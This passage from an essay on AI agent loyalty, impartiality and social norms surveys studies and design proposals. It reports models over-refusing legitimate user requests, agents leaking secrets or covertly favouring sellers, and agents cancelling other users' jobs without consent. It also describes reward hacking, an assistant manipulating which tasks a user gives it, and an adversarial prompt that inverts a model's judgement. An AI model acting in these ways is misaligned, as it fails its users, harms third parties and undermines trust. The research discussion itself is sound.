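Anonymity means that a robot following the formula gives its owner no more weight than a stranger, which many owners would dislike. Many developers are trying to build agents that favor the person they represent. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes an agent selling a used car for someone who is asking $15,000 but would secretly accept $12,000. When a buyer asks for the lowest price, the agent reveals it, failing the seller because it tries to help whoever it is talking to.

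Li and Shi tested 13 language models on conversations like this one. Nine failed in fewer than 20% of cases. Three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing the user's legitimate requests rather than by giving away secrets. Better prompts and extra training reduced one kind of failure only by increasing the other. Li works for Pine AI, a company whose agents handle phone disputes for customers, so he has a commercial interest in loyal agents, but the test also covers duties to third parties. For example, an agent fails if it names the other witnesses to an incident, even if it reveals nothing about its user.

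Some designs leave out other people's interests. *Loyal Agents* (2026) gives a prompt that tells an agent to consider the user's objectives, which information from others may be biased, and which private facts to protect. The prompt ends with the question of what "best advances the user's long-term interests", and none of its questions is about the interests of the person the agent is dealing with.

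The best argument for loyalty is that an agent that isn't loyal to its user may serve the company that runs it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a shopping agent with secret instructions to favour certain sellers, even when they charge more. The user gets the item within budget and never finds out that they could have paid less. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, argue that agents controlled by the dominant technology companies would deepen surveillance and make it harder for users to leave, and that users should control their own agents instead.

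Partiality is also a normal part of human life. *The Special Obligations Objection* points out that many people would think it wrong for parents not to put their own children first. But Lange, in *The Ethics of Partiality*, defines partiality as special concern for ourselves and for people with whom we have a special personal relationship. A delivery robot has no such relationship with its customer, so its partiality needs another basis, such as its role or the customer's right to look after their own interests.

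If a machine's permission to favor its user comes from the user's own right to do so, it has the same limits. A car seller may keep their lowest price secret, so their agent may too. A person carrying shopping may not let someone fall into a hole to save the eggs, so their robot may not either.

### The case for counting everyone

*AI Agents and the Law* sets a looser limit, under which an agent should be loyal to its user unless its actions would break the law. In many countries the law does not oblige a passer-by to rescue a stranger, so a robot could walk past the hole and still meet this standard. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that conversational agents should owe users duties like those of a trustee. It suggests considering, besides legality, how severe and how likely a harm is, and whether it falls on the user alone or on others. By that standard, an agent could tell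 an adult about vaping but would need a stronger reason to help with something that endangers the neighbours.

Third parties deserve particular consideration because they never agreed to deal with the machine. In one of the grid worlds that Yang and colleagues generated, a box trapped a bystander in a corner. The assistant could have moved any box at any time, but it learned to leave this one because its user never needed to go to that corner. A rule against causing harm would not have changed its behaviour, because it did nothing to the bystander. The assistant needed a rule that gave some weight to the bystander's situation.

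The argument for impartiality is strongest when the machine does the work of a public institution. *The Special Obligations Objection* notes that people want judges and policy-makers to be unbiased, whether or not they think parents should be. A robot distributing water after a flood is in a similar position, so it should not serve its operator's friends first. Utilitarians go further and hold that everybody always deserves full and equal consideration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) observes that this is hard to reconcile with how most people live, since most of us considerably favor family and friends.

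### One agent each, or one agent for everyone?

A defender of loyal agents could reply that third parties should have agents too. If everybody had an advocate, nobody would go unrepresented, and the agents could settle conflicts between themselves. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested how well this works. They compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users. They used five language models and four simulated settings:

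- **API key:** 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
- **Merge queue:** Four programmers want their changes tested and added to a product before a deadline, but there isn't time for all of them.
- **Clinic:** Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, so each new appointment displaces a routine one.
- **Personal assistant:** 4 to 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one of them has a special request.

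The table gives results for two Claude models when team agents could message one another. The first two rows show the value of the work completed, as a share of the best possible value. The clinic row shows how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
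| API key | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the personal assistant setting, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as the teams. Without messaging, the API key teams achieved only 7% and 2% of the best possible value.

Excessive loyalty does not seem to have been the main problem. In the API key setting, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the personal assistant setting, the special request was almost always sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases it had not arrived when the agent ordered. GPT and Qwen agents did interfere with other users, stopping or shrinking their computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did.

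Simple changes closed much of the gap. When the software stopped agents from placing an order until they had read their messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of the runs they had previously failed, compared with 46% when they tried again without that restriction. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 teams' success to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. The study is therefore good evidence that a group of loyal agents will not reliably reach a fair or efficient arrangement without help, but weak evidence against loyalty itself.

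The results also depend on what counts as a good outcome. In the API key and merge queue settings, Paliskara and colleagues used the utilitarian rule of adding up the value of completed work. Runs in which agents interfered with other people's jobs usually scored higher than runs without interference, even though some researchers woke up to find that a stranger's agent had cancelled their work.

A single coordinator also has problems. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* lists private information, distinct roles and conflicting objectives among them. In the car sale, the coordinator would know both the seller's lowest price and the buyer's highest, and both people would have to trust it.

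Paliskara and colleagues also tried a mixed arrangement for the API key setting. Each user kept their own agent, and an extra agent with no jobs of its own led the team. When the researchers told this leader to rank jobs strictly by value, the teams of 4 and 8 did better than the coordinator. The comparison was slightly uneven, because they had told the coordinator only to do its best for everyone. The arrangement resembles a court, with a neutral judge presiding over lawyers who represent each side. It also needs somebody with the authority to appoint the leader, and there may be no such person on a public street.

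Where there is no leader, each agent could apply the limit itself. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot could help its user freely as long as it doesn't reduce the group's long-term power. In the earlier two-person example, with *x* = 1 and counting only the present, a robot whose user has 8 goals may not halve the options of a stranger who has 2, however much the user would gain. If the user has 2 goals and the stranger has 8, the robot may halve the stranger's options to double the user's, because P rises from 0.68 to 1. The limit protects strangers who have few options, but it lets the robot take options from those who have more without asking them.

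## Why base the machine's conduct on social norms?

The limit that Heitzig and Potham suggest in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* would let a robot take options, without asking, from a stranger who has plenty. Most people would not do that, even without a formula to stop them, because they follow norms about what belongs to whom. In *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2018) argues that robots should follow social norms too.

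### The argument from trust

His argument has five steps:

1. People gain a great deal by cooperating. They can divide up work, share costs and spend less on protecting themselves from one another.
2. Cooperation requires trust, which means making oneself vulnerable to others because one expects them to behave well.
3. An agent that maximises only its own utility exploits this vulnerability whenever that pays. People who expect this stop trusting, and cooperation ends.
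4. Social norms, in which Kuipers includes morality, law and convention, discourage people from exploiting each other. Strangers can then trust one another without negotiating first.
5. Robots that drive among people or care for them depend on the same trust, so their designers must make them follow the norms.

In Kuipers's account, societies need trust, and they have morality because it encourages people to be trustworthy. This reverses a familiar explanation, in which morality comes first and people trust those who behave morally.

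He supports the third step with the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police hold two prisoners, A and B, in separate rooms and invite each to testify against the other. The table shows how long they spend in prison.

| Choices | A's years | B's years | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A stays silent, B testifies | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A testifies, B stays silent | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Both testify | 3 | 3 | 6 |

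In the Prisoner's Dilemma, prisoner A serves one year less by testifying, whatever prisoner B does. A serves no years instead of one if B stays silent, and three instead of four if B testifies. The same is true for B. If each minimises their own sentence, both therefore testify and serve three years, although they would have served one year each if both had stayed silent. Kuipers worries that robots will behave like these prisoners, because the leading AI textbook defines a rational agent as one that maximises its own expected utility.

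### Altruists escape the dilemma

The result changes if each prisoner counts both sentences equally. A now compares the totals in the last column. If B stays silent, the total is two years if A stays silent and four if A testifies. If B testifies, the total is four years if A stays silent and six if A testifies. Staying silent is better in both cases, so two altruists cooperate without needing to trust each other.

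The prisoners don't have to be perfect altruists to stay silent. Testifying always takes one year off A's sentence and adds three to B's. If A gives B's years a weight of *k*, testifying changes A's score by 1 − 3*k*, which is negative whenever *k* is more than a third. The dilemma is therefore an objection to selfish utility functions, not to ones that give other people's welfare enough weight.

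Kuipers grants that utility can in principle include everyone's welfare. *Toward Morality and Ethics for Robots* (Kuipers, 2016) objects that such a function is "far more difficult to evaluate" and that AI researchers seldom seriously propose one, and Kuipers (2023), in *AI and Society*, adds that game theorists seldom define utility this way. But the designs in the previous two sections do score other people's safety, options or power, so it is not much of an objection to them that such functions are rare.

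The prisoner's dilemma still applies to a machine that is altruistic only towards its user. Suppose each prisoner has a loyal agent that decides for them. A's agent gives no weight to B's years in prison, so it testifies, and B's agent does the same. Both users serve three years, even though each agent tried to help its user.

Selfish players can also learn to cooperate if they meet repeatedly. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes Tit-for-Tat, a strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move, which many researchers consider the best for the repeated game. A robot on a pavement meets most people only once, so they have no later chance to respond in kind. Norms can help because bystanders may object on a stranger's behalf. However, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* notes that norms often create a second free-rider problem. Everyone in a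 queue benefits when somebody challenges a queue-jumper, but each person would prefer somebody else to do it.

### Two altruists still need a convention

A better argument for norms comes from situations in which nobody is selfish. Suppose two robots stand near the hole in the pavement as two people walk towards it. Each robot has time to stop one person, and both have the same utility function, which counts the people saved. The robots save both people if they go to different people, but only one if they go to the same person.

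There are two equally good ways to divide the work, and the utility function gives no reason to prefer either. Each robot's best choice depends on what the other will do. If both choose at random, they go to the same person half the time and the other person falls in. A convention such as "take the person on your own side" would prevent this, whereas more concern for the walkers would not. Almost any convention will do as long as both robots follow it.

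Kuipers's main example of a useful norm, driving on one side of the road, has the same structure. If everybody could drive anywhere on the road, all drivers would have to go slowly and watch out for one another, however kind they were. Once they all keep to the right, or all keep to the left, everyone travels faster and more safely. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute extends the point to written law, which works only if police, judges and presidents choose to comply, and each decides partly based on what they expect the others to do.

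A machine can follow social norms and still have a utility function. When nearly everybody drives on the right, a robot that predicts traffic well and wants to avoid collisions will drive on the right too, because its calculation includes the convention as a fact about other drivers. But the other drivers also have to predict the robot, which is much easier if it follows a rule of keeping right than if it recalculates the best side at every bend.

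### Hard to specify, slow to compute

Kuipers's other objections apply to altruistic utility functions as well as selfish ones. One is that they are hard to write. He compares writing them to decision analysis in medicine, where experts list the possible outcomes of a treatment, search the literature for probabilities, and interview the patient at length to learn how much each outcome matters. They then test how much the answer changes if their estimates are wrong. Nobody can do this for a driver who has a second to react.

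Kuipers accepts, though, that a concise model allows efficient calculation once it is built, and Winfield's robot simulated 30 actions in half a second. Both points weaken the objection about speed. The slow part is deciding what belongs in the model. Designers can do that in advance, but they will leave things out. Kuipers (2022), in *Trust and Cooperation*, calls a well-formulated model a valuable tool and warns that a poorly formulated one may lead the agent to exploit people who have trusted it.

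Written norms also leave things out. Kuipers says that rules always have exceptions in practice, and that a robot may struggle to recognise the categories they rely on, such as "non-combatant" in the laws of war. But designers who use norms don't have to start from nothing. A community has usually tried its norms on many more cases than a design team could think of, and people already know roughly what the norms require.

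### When the sum recommends something repellent

Another objection is that adding up welfare can justify terrible acts. In a well-known example, a surgeon has sedated a healthy patient for a colonoscopy, while five other patients will die without organ transplants. The surgeon could save the five by killing the healthy patient and using the organs.

Kuipers thinks this sum is too narrow. If people learned that surgeons were willing to kill patients, many would avoid colonoscopies, and more of them would die of undetected cancer. A utilitarian who counted those deaths would leave the patient alone if the killing would become public, but not if the surgeon was sure of keeping it secret. The norm against killing patients forbids it in both cases, which is why patients are willing to be sedated.

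A machine has another reason not to treat its choices as secret or isolated. Kuipers points out that when self-driving cars share the same ethical knowledge, the behaviour of one is evidence about all the others. A single betrayal could therefore discredit every copy. The robot by the hole faces a milder version of this problem. A collision may be better than a fall, but pedestrians may keep away from robots that knock people over whenever their calculations favour it. A robot that shouts first would lose less trust.

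Kuipers calls his position a kind of rule utilitarianism, the view that the right rules are those with the best overall effects. He therefore uses utility to judge norms and to review decisions afterwards, but not to choose actions in the moment. He disagrees with utility theory less than the contrast between norms and utility suggests.

His account also depends on people trusting machines that follow norms, and the evidence he cites is mixed. In one experiment, people read about humans and robots in dilemmas where one death would prevent several. They blamed robots for not making the utilitarian choice but blamed humans for making it, so a robot that copied the norms for human conduct would have disappointed them. In another, people trusted a robot's advice in an emergency even after seeing signs that it was malfunctioning. Designers therefore can't treat public trust as proof that a robot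 is trustworthy.

### The critique of preferences

Even a perfectly altruistic machine needs some measure of what is good for people. AI researchers usually use people's preferences, which they estimate from choices or ratings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach "preferentist" and argues that preferences are the wrong target. On this account, people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is only evidence of what someone values.

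One objection to fixed utility functions is that preferences have gaps. Suppose someone must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may be unable to say which is better, without thinking the two are equally good. If the options were equal, a slightly higher salary in one country would settle the choice, but it often doesn't. A utility function cannot represent such a gap because it assigns each option a number, so one option must score higher or the two must tie. Such gaps may be common. Julia Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites a study in which about half the participants made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference.

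Defenders of utility theory reply that an agent with gaps in its preferences can be exploited. Suppose an agent holds A, can't rank A against B, and accepts a swap for B. A trader then offers it A minus a small amount of money, which it also can't rank against B, and it accepts again. It now has something plainly worse than what it started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that the agent can protect itself by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. It would then refuse the last trade, so rationality does not require a complete ranking.

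They also object that the usual reward function scores each moment separately and adds up the results. A care robot in the kitchen at six o'clock gets the same score whether or not it promised to be in the bedroom by then, unless the designers include past promises in the description of the present moment. The designers can do this, but they have to anticipate every kind of history that might matter.

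Adding up rewards across different tasks creates another problem. Suppose a designer lets the user's instructions determine what the assistant is rewarded for. Its total utility is then:

U = Σ R(sₜ, cₜ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, and cₜ is the context, such as the user's current instruction. Suppose the assistant earns 10 points for booking a restaurant and an average of 3 for disputing a bill, because disputes often fail. It can raise its total by persuading the user to request restaurant bookings instead of disputes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the assistant should rank outcomes only against others that follow the same sequence of instructions. It would then do each task as well as it could and have no reason to influence which task the user gave it. They admit that it is unclear how to build this into large systems.

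Preferences also change, sometimes for bad reasons. People adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings and come to want what those surroundings offer. A machine that satisfies only current preferences may reinforce such preferences and may also learn to shift people towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

There is a mathematical argument for combining preferences anyway. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if a machine and all the people it serves obey the axioms of expected utility theory and hold the same beliefs, and if the machine prefers whatever everybody prefers, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

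U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the proof's assumptions, though not its reasoning, because real people's preferences are incomplete and there is no neutral scale for comparing one person's utility with another's.

Some of these objections don't apply to machines that maximise people's options, because those machines don't need information about anybody's preferences. But they still put every outcome on a single scale, so the objection about gaps applies to them too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still consider reward functions suitable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a journey, where people are happy to trade quality against cost.

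### Standards that fit a role

One proposal is to hold machines with a wider scope to standards that fit their social role. A good assistant, for example, doesn't assume it knows exactly what its user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options and leaves the decision to them. It respects the values behind a request, lets those values develop, and avoids manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it may try to calm a user who wants to hurt someone in anger, and may refuse to take part.

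Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already use something like social norms when they train language models on human ratings. Developers often describe this training as matching human preferences. But the raters are usually judging how well a response meets a standard for assistants, such as being helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than how much they would personally enjoy it.

Different roles need different standards. In Li's example of a hospital, nurses may learn to focus on the whole patient and speak up for them, while physicians focus more on diagnosis and treatment. A model trained on the pooled preferences of both groups could blur this difference and suit neither job.

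*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025) explains such differences by the kinds of cooperation that people expect in a relationship, which it divides into care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. In a relationship based on care, such as that between parent and child, one person helps because the other is in need, and expects nothing specific in return. In a transaction, such as a sale, each side expects a fair exchange. People therefore judge a parent harshly for leaving their own child hungry, but may not blame a restaurant owner for refusing to feed a customer who won't pay.

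The hunger and the food could be the same in both cases, so a utility function that scores only the hungry person's welfare would treat the parent and the restaurant owner alike. Similarly, a care robot that finds its patient hungry should make them something to eat, but a delivery robot should not normally give its customer's dinner to a hungry passer-by.

A machine's reply can also be right in one role and wrong in another. Earp and colleagues describe a user who tells a chatbot that they feel lonely and depressed and have nobody to talk to. The chatbot says it can't discuss the user's personal life and recommends looking for help elsewhere. This might be a reasonable boundary for a maths tutor, but it would look like a fault in an app that screens people for mental health problems.

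In earlier studies of people in the United States, Earp and colleagues found that the norms attached to a relationship predicted moral judgements better than genetic relatedness, closeness or interdependence did. This is good evidence that people think in terms of roles, but not that the roles are fair, and they say that their model describes people's expectations without endorsing them. The expectations also vary. Neighbours may look after one another without keeping count in a farming village but owe each other very little in a city apartment block.

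A machine's role can also be less clear than a person's. Earp and colleagues compare it to a nanny's, who has a caring relationship with the child and a paid one with the parents. A care robot is similarly placed between its patient and the company that runs it, but parents usually care about the child, while the company may care mainly about revenue. A company can also change a machine's role. Some users of the companion app Replika reported being harmed when an update stopped it from returning their sexual advances.

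Roles can also be too narrow. The forum post *AI should be a good citizen not just a good assistant* argues that AI systems should sometimes do good without being asked, because good people do more than refuse to take part in bad things. The standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list for an assistant would stop it from harming a stranger, but they don't clearly require it to rescue one.

### Is norm-following just another utility function?

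A defender of utility functions can reply that a robot that follows norms also maximises utility. A utility function can assign 1 to every course of events in which the robot keeps the norms and 0 to every other. A robot that maximises this function behaves exactly like one that follows the norms. If the parent and the restaurant owner have different duties, the description of events that the function scores can include who they are.

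The reply is correct but proves little. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that one can describe almost any behaviour as maximising some utility function, even that of an "agent" that does nothing. A description that fits almost any behaviour gives designers no guidance about what to build.

Heitzig and Potham offer a more substantial reply. Their objective doesn't include norms, but it might still produce a robot that follows them. People rely on others to follow useful norms, so a robot that broke one would reduce people's power to reach their goals, which it is built to protect.

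They present this as a hypothesis, without formal analysis. They do prove a related result for a model with one perfectly rational person. If the robot can commit in advance to a course of action, doing so never lowers its score and usually raises it, because the person can plan better when they know what the robot will do. This supports the idea that a utility maximiser can value being predictable. But people are not perfectly rational, and keeping one's own commitments differs from following a community's norms.

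The derivation also covers only norms that generally help people reach their goals. A robot with this objective might have no reason to observe a mourning custom if ignoring it left everyone's options intact. It would follow even useful norms only as a means of helping people reach their goals. It might mislead people about one another, as in the example of the farmers in a drought, even though most communities have a norm against that. But it would have a reason to abandon a norm that holds people back, whereas a robot that simply follows norms would not.

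### What difference remains

Norms and utility functions can describe the same behaviour, but designers who start from norms tend to build different machines from those who start from utility functions. Turning a norm into a quantity to maximise can easily change what it requires. If a robot loses a point for every promise it breaks, it can get a perfect score by never promising anything. If it loses a point whenever anyone knocks a pedestrian over, it has a reason to knock one person over to stop a cyclist from hitting two. People who hold these norms expect neither result. A designer can correct the scoring until the robot behaves as those people expect, but the norm then determines the scores, which are only a way of writing it down.

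Social norms also let other people know what to expect from the machine. In the pavement example at the start, whether the robot went to help depended on how much weight its designers gave to the robot's own safety, which no pedestrian could have known. Pedestrians could know and rely on a norm such as "shout a warning, and step in if the person doesn't stop", and they could complain if the robot broke it.

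When two options can't be compared, a machine that follows the standards of a good assistant leaves the choice to the person it affects. A machine with a complete utility function makes the choice itself, either by picking one option or by treating them as equal and picking at random.

The last difference is who can revise the machine's conduct. A fixed utility function stays the same until its designers change it. If the people of a town decide that robots should no longer touch pedestrians without warning, a robot that tracks their norms can adjust without waiting for new weights from the manufacturer. It would adjust just as readily if the town came to accept robots that ignored some people's calls for help.

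## How can norms be written as rules that a robot can follow?

A pedestrian can follow a norm such as "shout a warning, and step in if the person doesn't stop" without further explanation, but a robot needs to be told which situations the norm covers, whether shouting is required or only allowed, and what counts as stepping in. Engineers have specified these details using logical notation, scored duties, descriptions of social roles and, since language models arrived, ordinary English.

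### A format for norms

Scheutz and Arnold (2016), in *Feats without Heroes*, propose a single format for norms:

C → (¬) {O, P} {α, σ}

A designer can write a norm as a rule that says an action α or a state of the world σ is obligatory (O) or permitted (P) in a context C. The optional symbol ¬ means "not". For example, C → O(α) means that the robot must do α in context C, and C → ¬P(α) means that it must not. C → ¬O(α) means only that the robot does not have to do α.

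In one of their cases, a robot is repairing a road with a jackhammer when a child runs after a ball, into the path of a car that cannot stop in time. A designer could give the robot three norms:

1. At work on the repair site → O(break up the marked surface)
2. A child in the path of a car → O(the child is out of the car's path)
3. People within reach → ¬P(swing the jackhammer)

Norm 2 is about a state, so the robot can choose how to bring that state about. It could carry the child away or block the car with its own body. Scheutz and Arnold point out that a robot could even remove one of its limbs and use it as a tool. If the designer had written O(shout a warning), which is about an action, the robot would satisfy the norm by shouting, even if the child couldn't hear it over the jackhammer.

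A norm about a state lets the robot choose how to bring that state about, but this makes it harder to follow than a norm about an action. To follow a norm about an action, the robot has to recognise the context and perform the action. To follow a norm about a state, it also has to predict which action will bring the state about, so it needs something like Winfield's consequence engine. Norms about states are also harder to enforce. Bystanders can tell whether a robot shouted, but they may disagree about whether a robot that failed to save a child did enough.

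The pavement norm combines both types. When someone is heading for the hole, the robot has an obligation to shout, which is an action. If the person keeps walking, the robot has an obligation to ensure that they stay out of the hole, which is a state.

The format doesn't settle conflicts between norms. The road-repair robot can't drill and rescue the child at the same time. In another of Scheutz and Arnold's cases, a care-home resident in severe pain asks for a painkiller a few hours early. The doctor has said that an early dose would do no harm, but left without authorising one. The robot is obliged to relieve the pain but isn't permitted to give the drug. It could try other means, such as comforting the resident, but they may not work. Scheutz and Arnold suggest giving obligations different weights in different contexts, and say that their approach does not determine which norms to include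 or how to rank them.

The wording of a norm can also cause problems, because the same movement could be described as "contacting with force", "hitting" or "assaulting", and the description may change how people judge it. A norm against hitting people might forbid the robot from pushing the child out of the car's way, depending on what its designer meant by "hitting".

### Weighing several duties

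A fixed ranking of norms would be too crude for the care home, because relieving severe pain may justify an early dose when relieving mild pain does not. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built a robot whose priorities depend on how much is at stake. As they explain in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, it balances "prima facie duties", which an agent should fulfil unless another duty overrides them. People should keep their promises, for instance, but may break a trivial one to prevent serious harm.

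The robot, a humanoid called Nao, reminds a patient to take medicine and can email an overseer, usually a doctor, if the patient doesn't comply. It has three duties: to prevent the harm that a missed dose might cause, to secure the benefit of the medicine, and to respect the autonomy of the patient, who the Andersons assume is a competent adult. Reminding the patient too often, or emailing the overseer too soon, would violate the third duty.

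The Andersons used a learning program to work out how the duties should trade off, instead of deciding this by hand. They gave it cases in which people had already judged which decision was right, from a field where they expected most ethicists to agree. The program then searched for a general principle that fitted those judgments.

In a simplified example, each duty gets a score from −2 (severely violated) to 2 (fully satisfied), and a patient refuses three different medicines. The table shows the scores for accepting each refusal.

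| Medicine | Preventing harm | Promoting welfare | Respecting autonomy | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin | 0 | −1 | 2 | Accept |
| Heart drug | −1 | −1 | 2 | Challenge |
| Arthritis drug | 0 | −2 | 2 | Challenge |

One principle that fits the three verdicts is to challenge the patient if the harm score is below 0 or the welfare score is −2. Another is to challenge if those two scores add up to −2 or less. If a missed dose would cause slight harm but no loss of benefit, the robot would challenge the patient under the first principle but accept under the second, and the verdicts give no reason to prefer either. The experts would have to judge more cases, and somebody would have to think of cases where the principles give different results.

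The Andersons' program produced a principle like the first one. The robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. Under this principle, no amount of respect for autonomy can make up for a failure to prevent harm, as it could in a weighted sum. Taken literally, though, the principle lets the robot challenge a competent adult over a trivial harm.

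Before the robot starts work, the doctor enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, and how long that harm would take to occur. The doctor also enters the greatest benefit of the medicine and how long that benefit would take to disappear. The robot uses these figures to update its scores as time passes. It reminds the patient as soon as a reminder is preferable to silence under the principle, and emails the doctor only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

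The robot can therefore justify a reminder by citing its principle, but its judgement depends on the accuracy of the doctor's figures. If the doctor overstates the harm, the robot will remind the patient too often. It also does not account for reasons outside its three duties, such as a patient skipping a sedative to stay awake for a visitor.

The Andersons think that machines should not decide alone when ethicists disagree. A reminder robot can hand such cases to a nurse, but the robot by the hole in the pavement has no time to ask anyone, and doing nothing is also a decision. The program's verdicts may also differ from social norms, because they reflect what experts consider right rather than what the residents of a particular care home expect of one another.

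The Andersons also imagine a more capable care robot, EthEl, with a duty to maintain itself. When its battery is full, the duty to do good takes priority and it offers to help residents. If a resident is in distress, the duty to prevent harm takes priority and it fetches a nurse. When nobody needs anything and its battery is low, it goes back to its charger.

### Norms attached to roles

A machine that moves between a shop, a ward and a street needs different norms in each. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, therefore group norms into "institutions". An institution lists roles, actions, objects and the norms that connect them. In football, for example, one norm is:

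must(goalkeeper, defend, own goal)

The norm doesn't mention any particular player or place. A separate step, called grounding, links the institution to a real situation. If children play in a meadow, grounding might make Tom the goalkeeper and two trees the goalposts. A robot team could use the same institution with different players and objects. Grounding is valid only if everyone can do what their role obliges them to do, so a robot that can't block a ball can't be the goalkeeper.

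Each norm also needs an exact meaning, which Tomic and colleagues define as the set of all possible histories that comply with the norm. A history satisfies "must" if everyone in the role performs the action at least once, and "before" if one action comes earlier than another. A program can then check whether a planned or recorded history complies with every norm.

*Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2019) turned these checks into rewards for a learning agent. At any moment, each norm is fulfilled, violated, or neutral if it is not yet either. The simulated robot, Robby, had to get a pack of batteries from a shop. The norms required it to take the right item, pay at the cash register, and take the item before paying.

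With three items on sale, Robby learned to shop properly from a single reward, which it received only after fulfilling every norm. With 13 items, it succeeded in just one of ten trials. The researchers then cut its input from 162 numbers to 39, keeping details only of things the norms referred to, and almost all trials succeeded.

The smaller input also let the robot reuse what it had learned. When the researchers changed the grounding from batteries to a drill, Robby bought the drill without further training. They then grounded the shop's norms in a factory, where "getting goods" meant lifting a box and "paying" meant leaving it at a disposal hatch. A factory robot using Robby's training completed the task in most runs, whereas robots that started from scratch made no real progress in four million steps. Norms written for roles can therefore greatly reduce how much a robot has to relearn,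 at least in simulation.

In a harder version, Robby also had to leave through the door after paying, and the researchers gave it part of the reward for each norm it fulfilled. They noted that a robot that breaks one norm can still collect rewards for the others, so it may settle for taking the right item and using the door without paying. Their remedy was to stop all further rewards after a violation or restart the run.

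The definitions can also be too literal. Tomic and colleagues define "must" so that the robot fulfils an obligation to pay as soon as it starts its payment routine, even if the payment fails. They note that designers can require successful execution instead, but the designers have to notice the problem first.

Missing norms are harder to fix. Suppose a customer collapses in the aisle. The shop institution has no norm about this, and Robby loses a small fraction of a point for every step it takes, so stopping to help would lower its reward. The researchers acknowledge that people follow the norms of several institutions at once, while their robot follows only one. Combining institutions would create conflicts that the method can't yet resolve. A history counts as compliant only if it fulfils every norm, so when two norms clash, the robot can't comply whatever it does.

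### Constitutions in plain language

All these methods require an engineer to translate norms into symbols. Roboticists in 2009 thought Asimov's laws of robotics were useless partly because the laws are in English, as Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. Language models have removed that obstacle, so a designer can now write a robot constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language, and put it at the start of the model's prompt.

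Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind produced constitutions automatically, starting with photographs of ordinary homes and offices taken by cameras on robots and people. A model that handles images and text suggested a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator made the change. The first model then generated several contexts for the new scene, wrote good and bad instructions for each, and wrote rules that would prevent the bad ones. One rule was never to point a running chainsaw at a living being.

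The researchers applied a similar process to injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. The model turned each report into a situation, such as slicing carrots on a mandoline, with actions that would make an injury more or less likely. The method can draw rules from either source, but the researchers used the images for the robot constitutions and the injury reports for test questions.

The most successful procedure for turning thousands of rules into a constitution went through them one by one. It added a rule only if the constitution didn't already cover it and if it created no ethical conflict with the existing rules.

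Automatic amendment then looks for exceptions:

1. A language model invents a situation in which following a rule would lead to a bad result.
2. It rewrites the rule to handle that situation.
3. It repeats the process until it finds no more problems, or for a set number of rounds.

Asimov's First Law might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. If the law is amended to require the robot to minimise harm, the surgery can go ahead, but the robot then has to compare harms, much as it would with a utility function.

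### What the agreement scores measure

Sermanet and colleagues tested the constitutions on their ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of situations and instructions. It contains about 2.9 million instructions, but people labelled only 1,140 of them as desirable or undesirable. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, classified each labelled instruction as violating the constitution or not. The score is how often its classifications matched the human labels.

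The best-known results are averages of two tests. In the normal test, the model applied the constitution. In the "adversary" test, the model was prompted to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to keep strictly to its constitution. This second test estimates how much the rules guide the model when its own judgement can't be trusted.

| Constitution | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
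| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules after five rounds of amendment | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Amending the 32-rule constitution raised its average from 68.7% to 80.6%, mostly through gains on the adversary test. In the normal test, the original 32 rules did worse than no constitution, and even the constitution with the highest average, 84.3%, beat having none by only about four points. Sermanet and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven because, without a constitution, they had to ask the model whether an instruction was undesirable, a vaguer question that is easier for the adversary prompt to reverse.

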